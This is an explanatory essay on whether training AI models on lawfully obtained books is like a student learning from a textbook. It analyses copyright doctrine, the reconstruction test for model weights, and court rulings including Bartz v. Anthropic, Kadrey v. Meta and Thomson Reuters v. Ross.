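# The Textbook Analogy for AI Training Data: Learning from Licensed Material and the Problem of Reconstructable Model Weights

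## Training data, model weights, licences and copyright

Suppose a company wants a language model that can answer chemistry questions. It buys a chemistry textbook, or pays the publisher for permission to use one, and trains a model on it along with a lot of other text. It then charges customers for access to the model. The customers never see the book, and the publisher gets one payment. Does the company owe anything more?

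People who think that restrictions on training data do not carry over to model weights often rely on the textbook analogy. They argue that training on lawfully obtained material is like reading a textbook, so whoever trained the model may freely use what it learned. The analogy usually comes with a limit called the reconstruction test, under which a model counts as repackaged data if someone can rebuild the original work from it.

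From 2024 the AI company Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away, and Anthropic used some of the scans to train the models behind its chatbot, Claude. It had earlier downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by three authors, describes both practices and treats the pirated copies quite differently from the purchased ones.

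Other companies pay for permission. Publishers had begun making training deals with AI companies by 2023, according to STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing*, and had already been licensing their texts for computer analysis for over a decade. In The Bookseller's *Wiley, Cambridge University Press and Oxford University Press confirm AI partnerships*, the academic publisher Taylor & Francis said it was protecting "limits on verbatim text reproduction", a concern similar to the one behind the reconstruction test.

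### What training does

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each piece of text that might come next. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) compares it to the simple function 2x + 5, which has a structure (multiply, then add) and two numbers. Changing the numbers changes the answer for the same x. A modern language model has a far more elaborate structure and billions of numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the model produces gibberish.

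Training needs text in numerical form, so software first splits it into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks), each with its own number. For example, a sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* begins "There are few people in England". The model receives "There are few" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training software compares those probabilities with the word Jane Austen wrote, "people", and adjusts the weights very slightly to make "people" more likely after those three words. It does this for every position in the passage, and then for the next batch of passages. Some passages make a different word more likely, such as a sentence in a Lemony Snicket novel that starts with the same three words but continues with "sights sadder".

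After enough repetitions, the weights settle at values that predict well across a very large body of text. The developer hopes they will also predict well on text outside the dataset, which engineers call generalisation, since a model that could only continue sentences from its training data would be of little use to a customer with a new question. A model trained on the chemistry textbook, for example, would be able to explain a reaction in words the textbook never used. However, training scores a correct guess at the author's favourite adjective the same way as a correct guess at a boiling point, because both are correct next tokens.

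When training stops, the company has a file of numbers. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper describe it as a fixed set of weights that encode information derived from the training data. They use the word "store" carefully because the file, unlike a database, has no separate entry for the chemistry book. Whether the file still contains some or all of the book is the question of memorisation.

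Producing text is a separate step. Software gives the model a prompt, receives probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the prompt and repeats. If it always picks the most likely token, the same prompt will generally produce the same answer. More often it picks partly at random. In Lemley and Cooper's example, "Harry" might lead to "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another. The weights stay the same between runs, so all the variation comes from how the software picks tokens.

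Most paying customers use a model through a product such as Claude or ChatGPT, where other software screens the model's inputs and outputs, and never handle the weights themselves. But anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. The U.S. Copyright Office cites more than six million downloads of one version of Meta's Llama 3 in a single month.

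### Three places where copying may occur

Copying may occur in the dataset, the weights and the outputs. Arguments about AI and copyright often go wrong because they confuse these three.

Copying is easy to establish for the training dataset, and hardly anyone disputes it. In *Bartz*, Anthropic's engineers made a working copy of a book from the company's digital library for the training set. They then made a cleaned copy without headers and page numbers, and turned that into a tokenised copy, which the training software copied repeatedly as it ran. Anthropic admitted that even estimating the total number of copies would be impractical. Most of those who commented to the U.S. Copyright Office agreed that gathering and preparing training data involves reproduction, or at least did not deny it.

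People disagree about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that they do not. Publishers and record companies replied with examples of models producing near-identical text and lyrics, which they took as proof that the weights still contained the works. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* similarly claimed that each finished model held compressed copies of their books. The court assumed this was true for the sake of its ruling, without deciding the point.

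An output is what the model produces in response to a prompt, and it may or may not match an existing work. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing passage, and the court noted that Anthropic had filters to prevent this. A text could therefore be present in the weights without any user ever seeing it.

A chatbot can also repeat an article that its model never trained on. Many chatbots look up web pages when a user asks a question and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court concluded that Google's Gemini chatbot may breach copyright in the way it uses publishers' articles to answer queries, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026). That conclusion concerns lookup, so it has little effect on the textbook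 analogy.

The textbook analogy is mainly about the dataset and what a company may do with a text it has lawfully obtained. It treats the finished model as the reader's knowledge. The reconstruction test applies to the model's weights, whether or not a customer ever extracts anything from them. An output that matches the book is good evidence that the book can be reconstructed from the weights. Neither idea justifies a chatbot printing a chapter on request. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks such outputs probably infringe, however the company obtained the book.

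### The reproduction right

In the United States, copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive rights to reproduce it, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and prepare derivative works such as translations. The reproduction right matters most for training. It covers copies of all or part of a work, including inexact copies that are substantially similar to the original.

Copyright covers only expression, so a textbook's author or publisher owns its explanation of ethanol's boiling point but not the boiling point itself. Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) gives the example of *Star Wars*, whose owners can stop a rival from selling its own version but have no claim on the general idea of people fighting in space.

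Buying a book does not transfer any of these rights. The buyer of a print copy may read it, lend it, resell it or cut it to pieces, but the law reserves making another copy to the rightholder. The company in the opening example paid full price in a shop, but it still has a legal problem because training on the book requires putting the text on a computer and copying it many times. Deleting the files afterwards does not help, since the U.S. Copyright Office considers the right engaged as soon as someone makes the copy. The company therefore needs either the rightholder's permission or a justification in law.

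### Licences and exceptions

A licence is permission from the rightholder, who can charge for it, attach conditions or refuse. Anthropic briefly looked into licences in the spring of 2024, when the person it had hired to acquire books sent an email or two to major publishers. According to the *Bartz* court, that person then let the conversations lapse and turned to buying books in bulk.

A copyright exception allows certain copying without permission. The rightholder receives nothing for it and in most cases cannot object. Whether an AI company relies on a licence or an exception determines who sets the limits on its use of the material. A publisher that licenses its textbook can ban verbatim reproduction in the contract. If the company instead buys the book and relies on an exception, the publisher has only the limits that the legislature and the courts have set.

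The main American exception is fair use. It is a flexible defence, which courts apply case by case, and the company that did the copying has to prove it. The statute lists four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use: copying that serves a new purpose, which courts call transformative, favours the copier, and commercial copying tends to count against it.
2. The nature of the work: creative writing gets stronger protection than a compilation of facts.
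3. The amount used: taking more of a work, or the heart of it, is harder to justify, though copying the whole can be fair if the purpose requires it.
4. The effect on the market: copying that replaces sales of the original, or lowers its value, weighs against the copier.

In *Bartz*, the court found for Anthropic on the purpose, amount and market effect of the training copies, but against it on the nature of the works. The last finding is a little surprising, because five of the authors' nine books were non-fiction. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, the court reached it because Anthropic had chosen the books for their expressive qualities. A company that chose a chemistry textbook only for its factual content might do somewhat better on this factor.

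The court held that the training was fair use overall. It approved scanning the purchased books on the separate, narrower ground that each digital copy replaced a paper one and was not shared outside the company. It found that all four fair use factors weighed against the pirated library. The parties later settled for $1.5 billion, and Aalto University's *Data, Copyright, and Ownership*, a course page on these disputes, gives 20 July 2026 as the date of final approval. The settlement binds its parties but sets no general rule about training.

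Other American courts have weighed the factors differently. Lemley and Cooper cite *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where a company had trained a legal research tool on a competitor's case summaries. The court rejected fair use, mainly because the tool was a substitute for the competitor's product.

European Union law has a list of specific exceptions rather than an open-ended defence of this kind. AI companies rely on the exception for text and data mining, meaning the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. The general rule, in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, allows anyone, including commercial companies, to copy works for mining on two conditions. They must have lawful access to the work, which a purchase or subscription would normally provide, and the rightholder must not have expressly reserved the use, for instance with a machine-readable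 notice on a website. This second condition, the "opt-out", makes Article 4 an unusual exception, since a publisher can exclude its own books and so push AI companies back towards a licence. Article 3 covers mining for scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions with lawful access, and has no opt-out.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has been asked in the Gemini case, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, whether training a commercial chatbot is text and data mining in the sense the directive intended. In the advisory opinion behind the November news report, Szpunar (2026) considers the training questions hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the articles in dispute. He still analyses them, concluding that using protected works for training involves acts of reproduction, and he examines the trained model separately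 from the stages that lead up to it. The judges may depart from his opinion.

Article 4 also allows a company to keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires. A company can easily comply with this for a dataset by deleting the files once training is over. But any copy inside the weights would last as long as the model does and would be included in every download of it.

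## The textbook analogy as an argument

Suppose a student buys the same chemistry textbook as the company, works through it over a winter and then charges $40 an hour as a tutor. The publisher earned the price of one book and has no claim on the tutoring fees. People who use the textbook analogy think the company should be in the same position as the student. Their argument has three premises:

1. Someone who lawfully obtains a textbook may learn from it, and sell the resulting skill, without further permission.
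2. Training takes from data what a reader takes from a textbook, which is general knowledge and not the text.
3. The law should treat acts alike if they are alike in the relevant respects.

They conclude that training on lawfully obtained material needs no further permission, unless the weights can give the material back.

### What the premises need

Hardly anyone disputes that the student may become a tutor. Reading is not among a copyright owner's exclusive rights. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's *Fair Learning* (2021), a law review article that set out much of the argument before ChatGPT existed, contrasts copyright with patents, whose owners control any use of an invention. But Lemley and Casey also point out that no statute guarantees a right to read. People are free to read paper books because reading one doesn't require copying it. Opening a file on a computer makes at least one copy,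 so the buyer of an e-book has fewer rights than the buyer of a paperback.

A student can read a textbook without copying it, but a company cannot train a model without copying the text. The analogy therefore extends to the company only if the law protects learning itself, and paper books merely made that easy because people could read them without copying. Lemley and Casey hold this view. A publisher can reply that the law has only ever left people free to read without copying.

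The claim about what training takes is factual and the most contested of the three. It might hold for one model but not another, or for most of a textbook but not the one page that thousands of websites quote. It is also ambiguous, since it could refer to what the developer wanted from the book or to what ended up in the weights, and a developer who wanted only the chemistry could still end up with a model that has memorised chapter four.

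Applying the principle of treating like acts alike requires deciding which similarities are relevant. Levy argues in *Learning from Textbooks vs Training AI* that the comparison fails because readers neither copy a textbook nor build something that saves everyone else from reading it. Levy advises the Copyright Clearance Center, a licensing body with an interest in the answer, but both differences are real. The company needs a licence or an exception, which the student never did, and the analogy can at most give a court a reason to apply an exception. Levy's point about replacement is harder to judge, because a good tutor also saves some pupils from opening the textbook, and differs from a chatbot with millions of users mainly in scale.

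The exception for weights that can reproduce the material follows from the claim that training takes only general knowledge from it. If the weights hold the text, training took more than that, and the argument fails for that text. But some students can recite a chapter from memory, and nobody thinks their brains infringe copyright. So anyone who accepts the exception must think that weights differ from human memory in some relevant way. One obvious candidate is that people can download weights but not a student's memory.

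### A weak version and a strong version

People use the analogy to defend two different conclusions. The weaker is that training is not in itself copyright infringement, and the stronger is that licence conditions on the data never apply to the model.

Suppose the publisher licenses its textbook to the company for non-commercial research, and the company trains a model on it and sells access to the model. Someone who holds only the weak version can agree that the company broke its promise and should be held responsible. On the strong version, the publisher might object to how the company handled the files, but it would have no say over the model.

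The three premises do not establish the strong version. They assume a student who bought a book in a shop and agreed to no conditions. A new employee who signs a confidentiality agreement before reading a firm's technical manual may also learn from it, but is not free to sell the know-how to a competitor. The strong version therefore needs a further premise, for example that nobody should be able to use a contract to claim more than copyright gives them. The venture capital firm a16z comes close to this position. It opposes requiring permission for "lawful learning" and asks policymakers to limit contracts that "evade copyright", which suggests that such contracts can be enforced today.

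AI companies also set conditions of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. According to The Decoder's *Nadella calls out AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic for banning distillation*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, finds this "ironic" in companies that rely on fair use for their own training. The ban is consistent with the weak version, since a company can think that copyright permits training and that customers should keep their promises. But a company that enforces such a ban can hardly argue that conditions on training material never extend to the resulting model.

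### Fair learning

Lemley and Casey defend something close to the weak version. They start from the rule that copyright leaves ideas and facts to the public. A person can get at the ideas in a work by reading it, which needs no permission, but a machine has to copy the whole work, so an owner who can forbid the copying also gains control over the ideas. To prevent this, they argue that when a developer copies a work to learn from its unprotected parts, courts should presume that the purpose favours fair use. Such copying should then be fair even if the work is highly creative and copied in full, unless the use directly interferes with the work's core market.

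Their typical case is a self-driving car. Its developer wants photographs of stop signs because they contain stop signs, and does not care about the photographer's choice of lighting. They rely on court decisions such as *Sega v. Accolade*, in which Accolade, a games company, copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The court allowed this because Accolade wanted the functional parts of the code, which copyright does not protect.

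They also have practical reasons. A training set may contain works by millions of owners, many of whom nobody can identify, so they think a right to refuse would usually stop the training without getting anyone paid. Damages can reach $150,000 per work, or hundreds of billions of dollars for millions of works. The licensing problem has eased for books, now that publishers and AI companies are making deals, but it still applies to photographs and web pages.

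This argument depends on which part of a work the developer gets value from, and very little on whether machines learn the way people do. Lemley and Casey describe machines as remarkably slow learners that need thousands or even billions of examples. Their argument therefore withstands the objection that a model is not a person, but it makes the developer's purpose crucial. They accept that fair use becomes a much harder question when a developer trains a system on songs to produce songs, though they think the learning itself might still be fair. They did not expect this problem to affect most language models, which they thought would need text to learn how people put words together, not for the quality of the prose.

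### How AI researchers and executives put it

The AI researcher Andrew Ng made the comparison in *Training Generative AI* (2023), a letter to readers of his newsletter. He wrote that programming students read other people's code and that he had seen aspiring artists at the Getty Museum copying masterpieces onto their own canvases. He asked whether it was fair for an AI system to learn similarly. He did not treat the answer as obvious, since a model can study far more images than any student and produce new ones far more cheaply. He listed compulsory payment to artists as one possible policy.

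In *AI is a Tool, Not a Separate Species* (2024), Ng relied on a different argument. Just as someone who is allowed to build a house may use a hammer, someone who is allowed to read the web and write something new should be allowed to automate that with AI. This avoids the question of whether a model resembles a reader, because the reader is now the person using the tool. The argument works well for a researcher who has software summarise fifty articles, but less well for a company training on millions of books that none of its staff will ever read. Ng saw a related weakness himself: people may breathe out carbon dioxide freely, but that does not mean machines may emit any amount of it.

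At an event in London in October 2024, Nadella asked whether reading a set of textbooks and creating new knowledge was fair use, and said that if everything were "just copyright" he should not be reading textbooks at all (Prescott, 2024, *Microsoft boss urges rethink of copyright laws for AI*, The Times). A reader needs no fair use defence, because copyright does not restrict reading. His question leaves out the copying involved in training, which does need a defence. In February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "models can learn like people can learn", in remarks carried by NewsDrum.

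Ng thinks AI should not reproduce large parts of a work verbatim or nearly verbatim, and Nadella said that "regurgitating" information would be infringement. Both limits apply to a model's output, so they are looser than the reconstruction test, which applies to the weights.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz* on the comparison with readers. Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, so Alsup had to resolve factual doubts about the training in the authors' favour.

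Anthropic's book collection began with piracy. In early 2021 its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, an online library of 196,640 books. He downloaded at least five million more from Library Genesis that June, and the company took at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. According to Alsup's order, Mann and the company knew all three were pirated. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Starting in 2024, Anthropic bought and scanned print books, including all nine books in the lawsuit.

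Anthropic argued that all this copying served a single purpose, training. Alsup disagreed and ruled separately on the training copies, the scanned books and the pirated library.

Alsup attributes the comparison with human learners to the authors. They argued that training Claude was like training a person to read and write, so they should be able to forbid it. He replied that authors cannot forbid anyone to learn from their books. People may have to pay to get a book, he wrote, but charging them each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing would be "unthinkable".

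The authors also objected that Anthropic wanted their creative expression. Alsup answered that a reader who memorises modern classics for their style and then writes in a blend of them plainly breaks no law. Finally, the authors feared that AI would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing books. Another judge of the same court rejected that comparison two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

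Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had taken more than general knowledge from the authors' books, and that they had memorised the books almost verbatim and could have recited them. He also accepted that Anthropic valued the books for their "good writing", the kind of purpose that Lemley and Casey thought harder to defend. He still found the training fair, largely because the authors did not allege that any of their text had reached a user. The ruling therefore supports the analogy's conclusion but not its exception for reconstructable weights, because the models that Alsup described would have failed the reconstruction test.

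Alsup's reasoning has a gap, though. The authors argued that even if people may learn this way, computers should not be allowed to. He answered that Claude writes new text, unlike the AI tool in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, which found existing court opinions. That difference may explain why Claude has a better defence than a search tool, but not why a machine should count as a reader. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, from a group that represents rightsholders, criticises him for giving little explanation beyond the comparison with an aspiring writer, and on this point the criticism seems fair.

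Anthropic lost on the pirated library. Its own lawyer had said at the hearing that a research purpose does not entitle anyone to "go and take any textbook you want", because that would destroy academic publishing. Alsup agreed, writing that a buyer can keep a textbook without paying again but that copying one from a pirate site is already infringement. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them, so he treated the library as a substitute for buying books. Buying a copy later would not excuse the piracy, though it might affect the damages. He doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the copy at once and then deleted it, but he did not decide that question.

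This fits the analogy rather well. A student who shoplifts a textbook is liable for the theft, but the shop still has no claim on the tutoring fees. However, the analogy assumes the reader obtained the book lawfully, so it does not help a company that obtained its training data unlawfully.

The ruling is also limited because the case involved no infringing outputs. Alsup wrote several times that such outputs would have made it a different case. He compared Anthropic's filters to the limits on Google Books, which shows only snippets so that users cannot read whole books. The developer of an open-weight model would find it harder to use this reasoning, because users can run the model without filters. Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, has called the ruling a landmark showing "that training AI on books is fair use under copyright law", according to Fortune's *Anthropic to pay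 authors $1.5 billion over pirated books used to train* (2026). That claim is broader than Alsup's decision, which does not bind other courts.

### The settlement

The claims over the pirated library were due to go to trial, but the parties settled first. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025 and has since retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Site). The $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $3,000 for each of the 482,460 listed books, before fees and expenses, which is four times the statutory minimum of $750 for ordinary infringement (Authors Guild, *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026).

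In return for the payment, authors and publishers gave up only their claims about Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025. The payment does not license future training, and they can still sue over outputs and over anything Anthropic does later. Anthropic must also destroy the files from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, along with any copies that originate from them. A model trained on those files might be such a copy, but Anthropic avoided that question for its products by stating that neither collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

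In August, law firms that had represented publishers and authors filed two notices of appeal over the lawyers' fees, as Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026) reported. At the end of that month, a class member who was unhappy with the payouts, among other things, also appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The settlement's administrators still expected to send the first payments in the week of 23 November 2026.

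### "Readers pay too"

A common reply to the analogy is that readers have to pay for their textbooks. Fortune (2025) quoted David Atkinson, who lectures on law and AI at the University of Texas at Austin. He asked why his students should have to pay for a textbook when Anthropic, then worth $60 billion, could take one from a pirate site. If learning is a transformative use, the students could make the same argument.

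The reply works well against companies that pirate books, and Alsup's ruling a month later largely agreed with it. It is also a problem for Lemley and Casey, whose presumption depends on why someone copies a work, not how they obtained it. They discuss the apparent unfairness of letting machines copy for free while people pay, and answer that people should benefit from fair learning too. For instance, they would probably have let Texaco's scientists photocopy journal articles for the data in them, which a court had refused to allow. But Texaco had paid for its journals, and Lemley and Casey do not explain why a student who wants only the chemistry should have to buy the book.

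The reply is much weaker against a company that bought the book. Readers pay for a copy, not for what they learn from it. Many pay the publisher nothing, because they borrow the book from a library or buy it second-hand, as Anthropic often did. People also don't usually pay to read public web pages, which are what Ng had in mind in his 2023 letter. If the company should be treated like a reader, it owes what a reader would owe, which for a used textbook might be $15 to a second-hand dealer.

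Publishers may feel that this misses the point, because they price textbooks on the assumption that other readers will need their own copies. The 500 students in a university chemistry course might buy a few hundred copies, whereas a company can buy one and answer questions from millions of people. The objection is serious, but it concerns scale and lost sales, and it would be just as serious if readers got all their books free.

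Alsup considered two claims of lost revenue. The authors said they could have charged Anthropic more for digital copies than for print. He accepted that they might have, but relied on an earlier Supreme Court decision that copyright does not include a right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. The authors also said they were losing a market for training licences. He assumed that such a market could develop and held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it. Congress could still create that entitlement, but this would give publishers a right against AI developers that they have never had against readers.

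## How machine training differs from human reading

If training is enough like reading, an AI company can claim to owe only what a reader owes. The U.S. Copyright Office rejected that comparison in its May 2025 report on AI training. It pointed out that learning does not excuse all copying, since a student could not claim fair use for copying every book in a library. It also thought that machines learn differently from people in ways that matter to copyright. People keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their own personalities and memories, whereas training makes perfect copies, analyses them almost instantly and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed and scale.

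The library example works well against anyone who thinks that wanting to learn is enough to justify copying. It has less force against a company that bought its books, because the student in the example copies books instead of buying or borrowing them. The point about perfect copies is weaker because it compares the dataset with a reader's memory. The dataset corresponds to the books on her shelf, which are also perfect copies, and the model's weights correspond to her memory. The files in the dataset do not show how much of the text the weights retain.

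### Copying

Copying is the difference between training and reading that has the clearest legal effect. In *Training on Trial*, a 2026 article in the Journal of the Copyright Society, Bruni objects to equating training with reading a book and then writing something new, and returns the focus to the act of reproduction.

Defenders answer that fair use should let a machine do what people may do freely without copying. The law professor Brauneis (2024) doubts this in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, an article in the Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts. He reviews the rules that help human authors learn cheaply, such as the freedom to lend and resell books, and finds no general exemption for learning. Authors usually pay, directly or indirectly, for most of the works they learn from. Reading needs no permission, but Brauneis thinks that the structure of copyright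 is based on the assumption of human limits, and that training probably exceeds them. The Copyright Office quoted him on this point.

The two sides therefore disagree about why the law doesn't restrict reading. Lemley and Casey think it is because everyone should have access to ideas, a reason that would apply equally to training. Brauneis argues that the law could leave readers alone because one reader can make only limited use of a book. If he is right, the other differences between people and machines matter a great deal, even though no statute mentions them.

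### Learning by prediction

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California observed that a language model learns by predicting missing words, billions or trillions of times over (*Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, 2025). "This is not how a human reads a book," he wrote. That is true, although some students do learn by filling in missing words on flashcards.

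Chhabria made this point in Meta's favour. Law professors supporting the authors had argued that training on a book is like a person reading it, so Meta was using the books for their ordinary purpose, which is not transformative. The textbook analogy exposes AI companies to this argument. Publishers sell chemistry textbooks to people who want to learn chemistry, so if the model is a pupil, the company copied the book for the same purpose the publisher sells it for. Chhabria instead treated the model as a tool that people use to edit emails, translate passages or write code, and he found Meta's use highly transformative.

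The details of how a model predicts text helped Meta less when Chhabria considered the nature of the books. Meta said it had only wanted their "functional elements", such as statistics about word order, word frequency, grammar and syntax. Chhabria answered that people express their ideas through those choices, and that a model needs well-written text to learn to write well. He contrasted this with the search tool in Google Books, which would work equally well on books full of gibberish. His answer counts against Lemley and Casey's expectation that most language models would need text for something other than the quality of its prose. However, Chhabria gave this factor little weight overall.

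Brauneis also rejects the claim that training is a "non-expressive use", separating three meanings of "expression". The first is the words and other choices that make up a work, which both training and human learning use. The second is the kind of similarity that infringes copyright. Training rarely uses expression in this sense, but human learning rarely does either, so a rule based on it would have to excuse all learning. The third is what a work makes someone feel. Only this meaning separates machines from people, because a computer cannot enjoy a novel. Brauneis thinks this difference should not exempt developers, since copyright protects the educational value of works as well as their entertainment value.

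He then cites the same lack of feeling as a reason to doubt that training is equivalent to reading. This is a little awkward, because a bored student who feels nothing about her chemistry textbook is still reading it, and the publisher has no more claim on her than on an enthusiastic student.

### Scale, speed and duplication

A company can train a model on millions of textbooks, far more than the few hundred a diligent student might read in her life. It can also copy the trained model exactly and sell access to every copy, whereas a university has to teach each new chemist from the beginning. Neither difference is an infringement in itself, just as reading quickly doesn't oblige a person to pay the publisher more.

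Scale can help either side in the fair use analysis. Chhabria imagined a professor who copies a book for a student, and the student uses what she learns from it to do great things. He thought Meta had a better case than the professor because it had made a tool that anyone could use to write or to develop software, which could lead to far more creative expression than teaching individuals can. But people can also use such a tool to compete with the authors whose books it was trained on.

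Defenders can fairly reply that mass duplication is nothing new. A chemist who reads fifty textbooks and writes a better one in her own words may sell a million copies and owe the fifty authors nothing. But her book is fixed, so a reader whose question it does not answer still needs another book, whereas a model can keep answering new questions and writing new books. Generative AI is also expected to earn far more than a chemistry textbook. Meta estimated that it would bring the company between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years.

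### *Kadrey v. Meta*

In *Kadrey*, thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta at first wanted licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on them. But some publishers never replied, and the training rights generally belonged to individual authors. In spring 2023, after the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books it had downloaded from Library Genesis. In total, it downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books from pirate sites.

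Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025, two days after Alsup's decision in *Bartz*. However, he wrote that training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases.

Judge Chhabria rejected Judge Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because it ignored the effect on markets. He did not deny that models learn, but he thought teaching children to write was "not remotely like" building a product that lets a single person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. A class of thirty children might eventually produce one or two novelists, which would barely affect the market for novels.

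Chhabria rejected the two other kinds of harm that the authors mainly relied on. They said Llama could reproduce snippets of their books, but the snippets were too short to replace a book. They also said they had lost fees for training licences. Chhabria considered this circular, because the owner of a work can always say that the copier should have paid for a licence. If the missing fee counted as harm, the owner would win this factor in every case.

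Chhabria thought a third theory, market dilution, was much more promising. On this theory, a model harms authors by helping people produce so many books on the same subjects or in the same genres that the originals lose sales or go unnoticed, even if none of the new books copies protected expression. He expected news articles and gardening guides to suffer more than memoirs, which people often read because of who wrote them. AI-generated books probably wouldn't hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but they might stop a new writer like her from selling enough to keep writing.

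Meta argued that only infringing outputs should count. Chhabria replied that a reader who buys an AI-generated romance novel instead of a human one has still replaced one with the other. Meta also cited *Sega v. Accolade*, but Chhabria distinguished that case because Accolade's competing games did not benefit from any creative expression in Sega's code, whereas training on good writing improves a model's output. He answered the objection that dilution had never decided a case by saying that no earlier technology could generate millions of competing works.

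Meta won because the plaintiffs barely argued market dilution, which neither their complaint nor their motion mentioned. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales in the short period he studied. The plaintiffs' expert report in reply briefly discussed AI-generated books "flooding Amazon", but it did not show that Llama could write such books, that they competed with Silverman's memoir or the plaintiffs' other works, or how many sales they took.

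The authors also needed a comparison that would be hard to make, because Chhabria thought the right baseline was a world in which language models exist but have not trained on copyrighted books. Under that baseline, a publisher would have to show how much worse a model would be at writing chemistry textbooks if it had never trained on a copyrighted one, and how many sales the publisher loses because of that difference.

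He admitted that his finding of no significant market harm might be "in significant tension with reality". The decision affected only the thirteen plaintiffs and left open their separate claim that Meta had uploaded pirated books to others while downloading them. Since Meta won, his views on dilution did not decide the case, and other courts are free to ignore them.

### Is dilution the right kind of harm?

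Market dilution is the best argument against treating a model like a reader, but it is hard to square with the rest of copyright law. As Bruni points out, copyright traditionally does not protect style, while the dilution theory counts harm from works that may share only a style with the originals. A publisher cannot sue a chemist for writing a better textbook, however many sales it loses, but under the dilution theory it might win against an AI company because customers using its model wrote many mediocre but lawful textbooks.

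Chhabria reasonably answers that fair use is a defense to copying. The chemist who read her rivals' books needs no defense because she made no copies, but the company did make copies, and a court deciding whether to excuse them may ask what would happen to authors if everyone did the same. This means, however, that the flood of new books matters legally only because training involves copying. Someone who defends training and sees the copying as a technicality will therefore see market dilution as one too.

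Bruni also suggests that training may do harm even without lost sales, by taking expressive value from books without supporting the incentives to write them. This is harder to accept as a difference from reading, because a novelist who learned her craft from second-hand paperbacks also took expressive value from them and paid their authors nothing.

There was early disagreement about the facts too. The day after the ruling, Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad access to authors' works, wrote in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) that the evidence so far suggested AI tends to enhance human work more than replace it. That may have been a fair reading in June 2025, but models have improved so much since that it is poor evidence about today's book market.

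### Market dilution after *Kadrey*

The Copyright Office endorsed the market dilution theory a month before Chhabria did, while acknowledging that this was uncharted territory. But on 1 September 2026 the Justice Department argued that training is fair use, in a statement filed in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI. It called the dilution theory "deeply flawed" for finding harm in non-infringing works, according to ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*.

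The law professor Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, thought the department was mostly right, noting that it separates the training process from any infringing outputs that come later. Sag has a stake in the argument because Chhabria had cited one of his articles for the view that only infringing outputs should count, and then rejected that view. On the other side, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argued in a brief in the same litigation that markets for training licences already exist, that harm to them counts, and that OpenAI should not rely on *Kadrey* or *Bartz*.

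The most important ruling since *Kadrey* came on 29 September 2026, when a federal appeals court upheld the decision against Ross over its use of Thomson Reuters' case summaries. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that Ross had aspired to compete directly with the owner of the summaries and had used them for a highly similar purpose. The competition differed from that in *Kadrey* because Ross's tool was not generative. It could take Thomson Reuters' customers but could not flood the market with new writing.

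In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) sees the decision as a warning to chatbot makers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The warning seems most apt for specialised products. A company that trained a model on one publisher's chemistry course to sell a replacement for it would look a lot like Ross, but a general chatbot that can also explain chemistry is a harder case.

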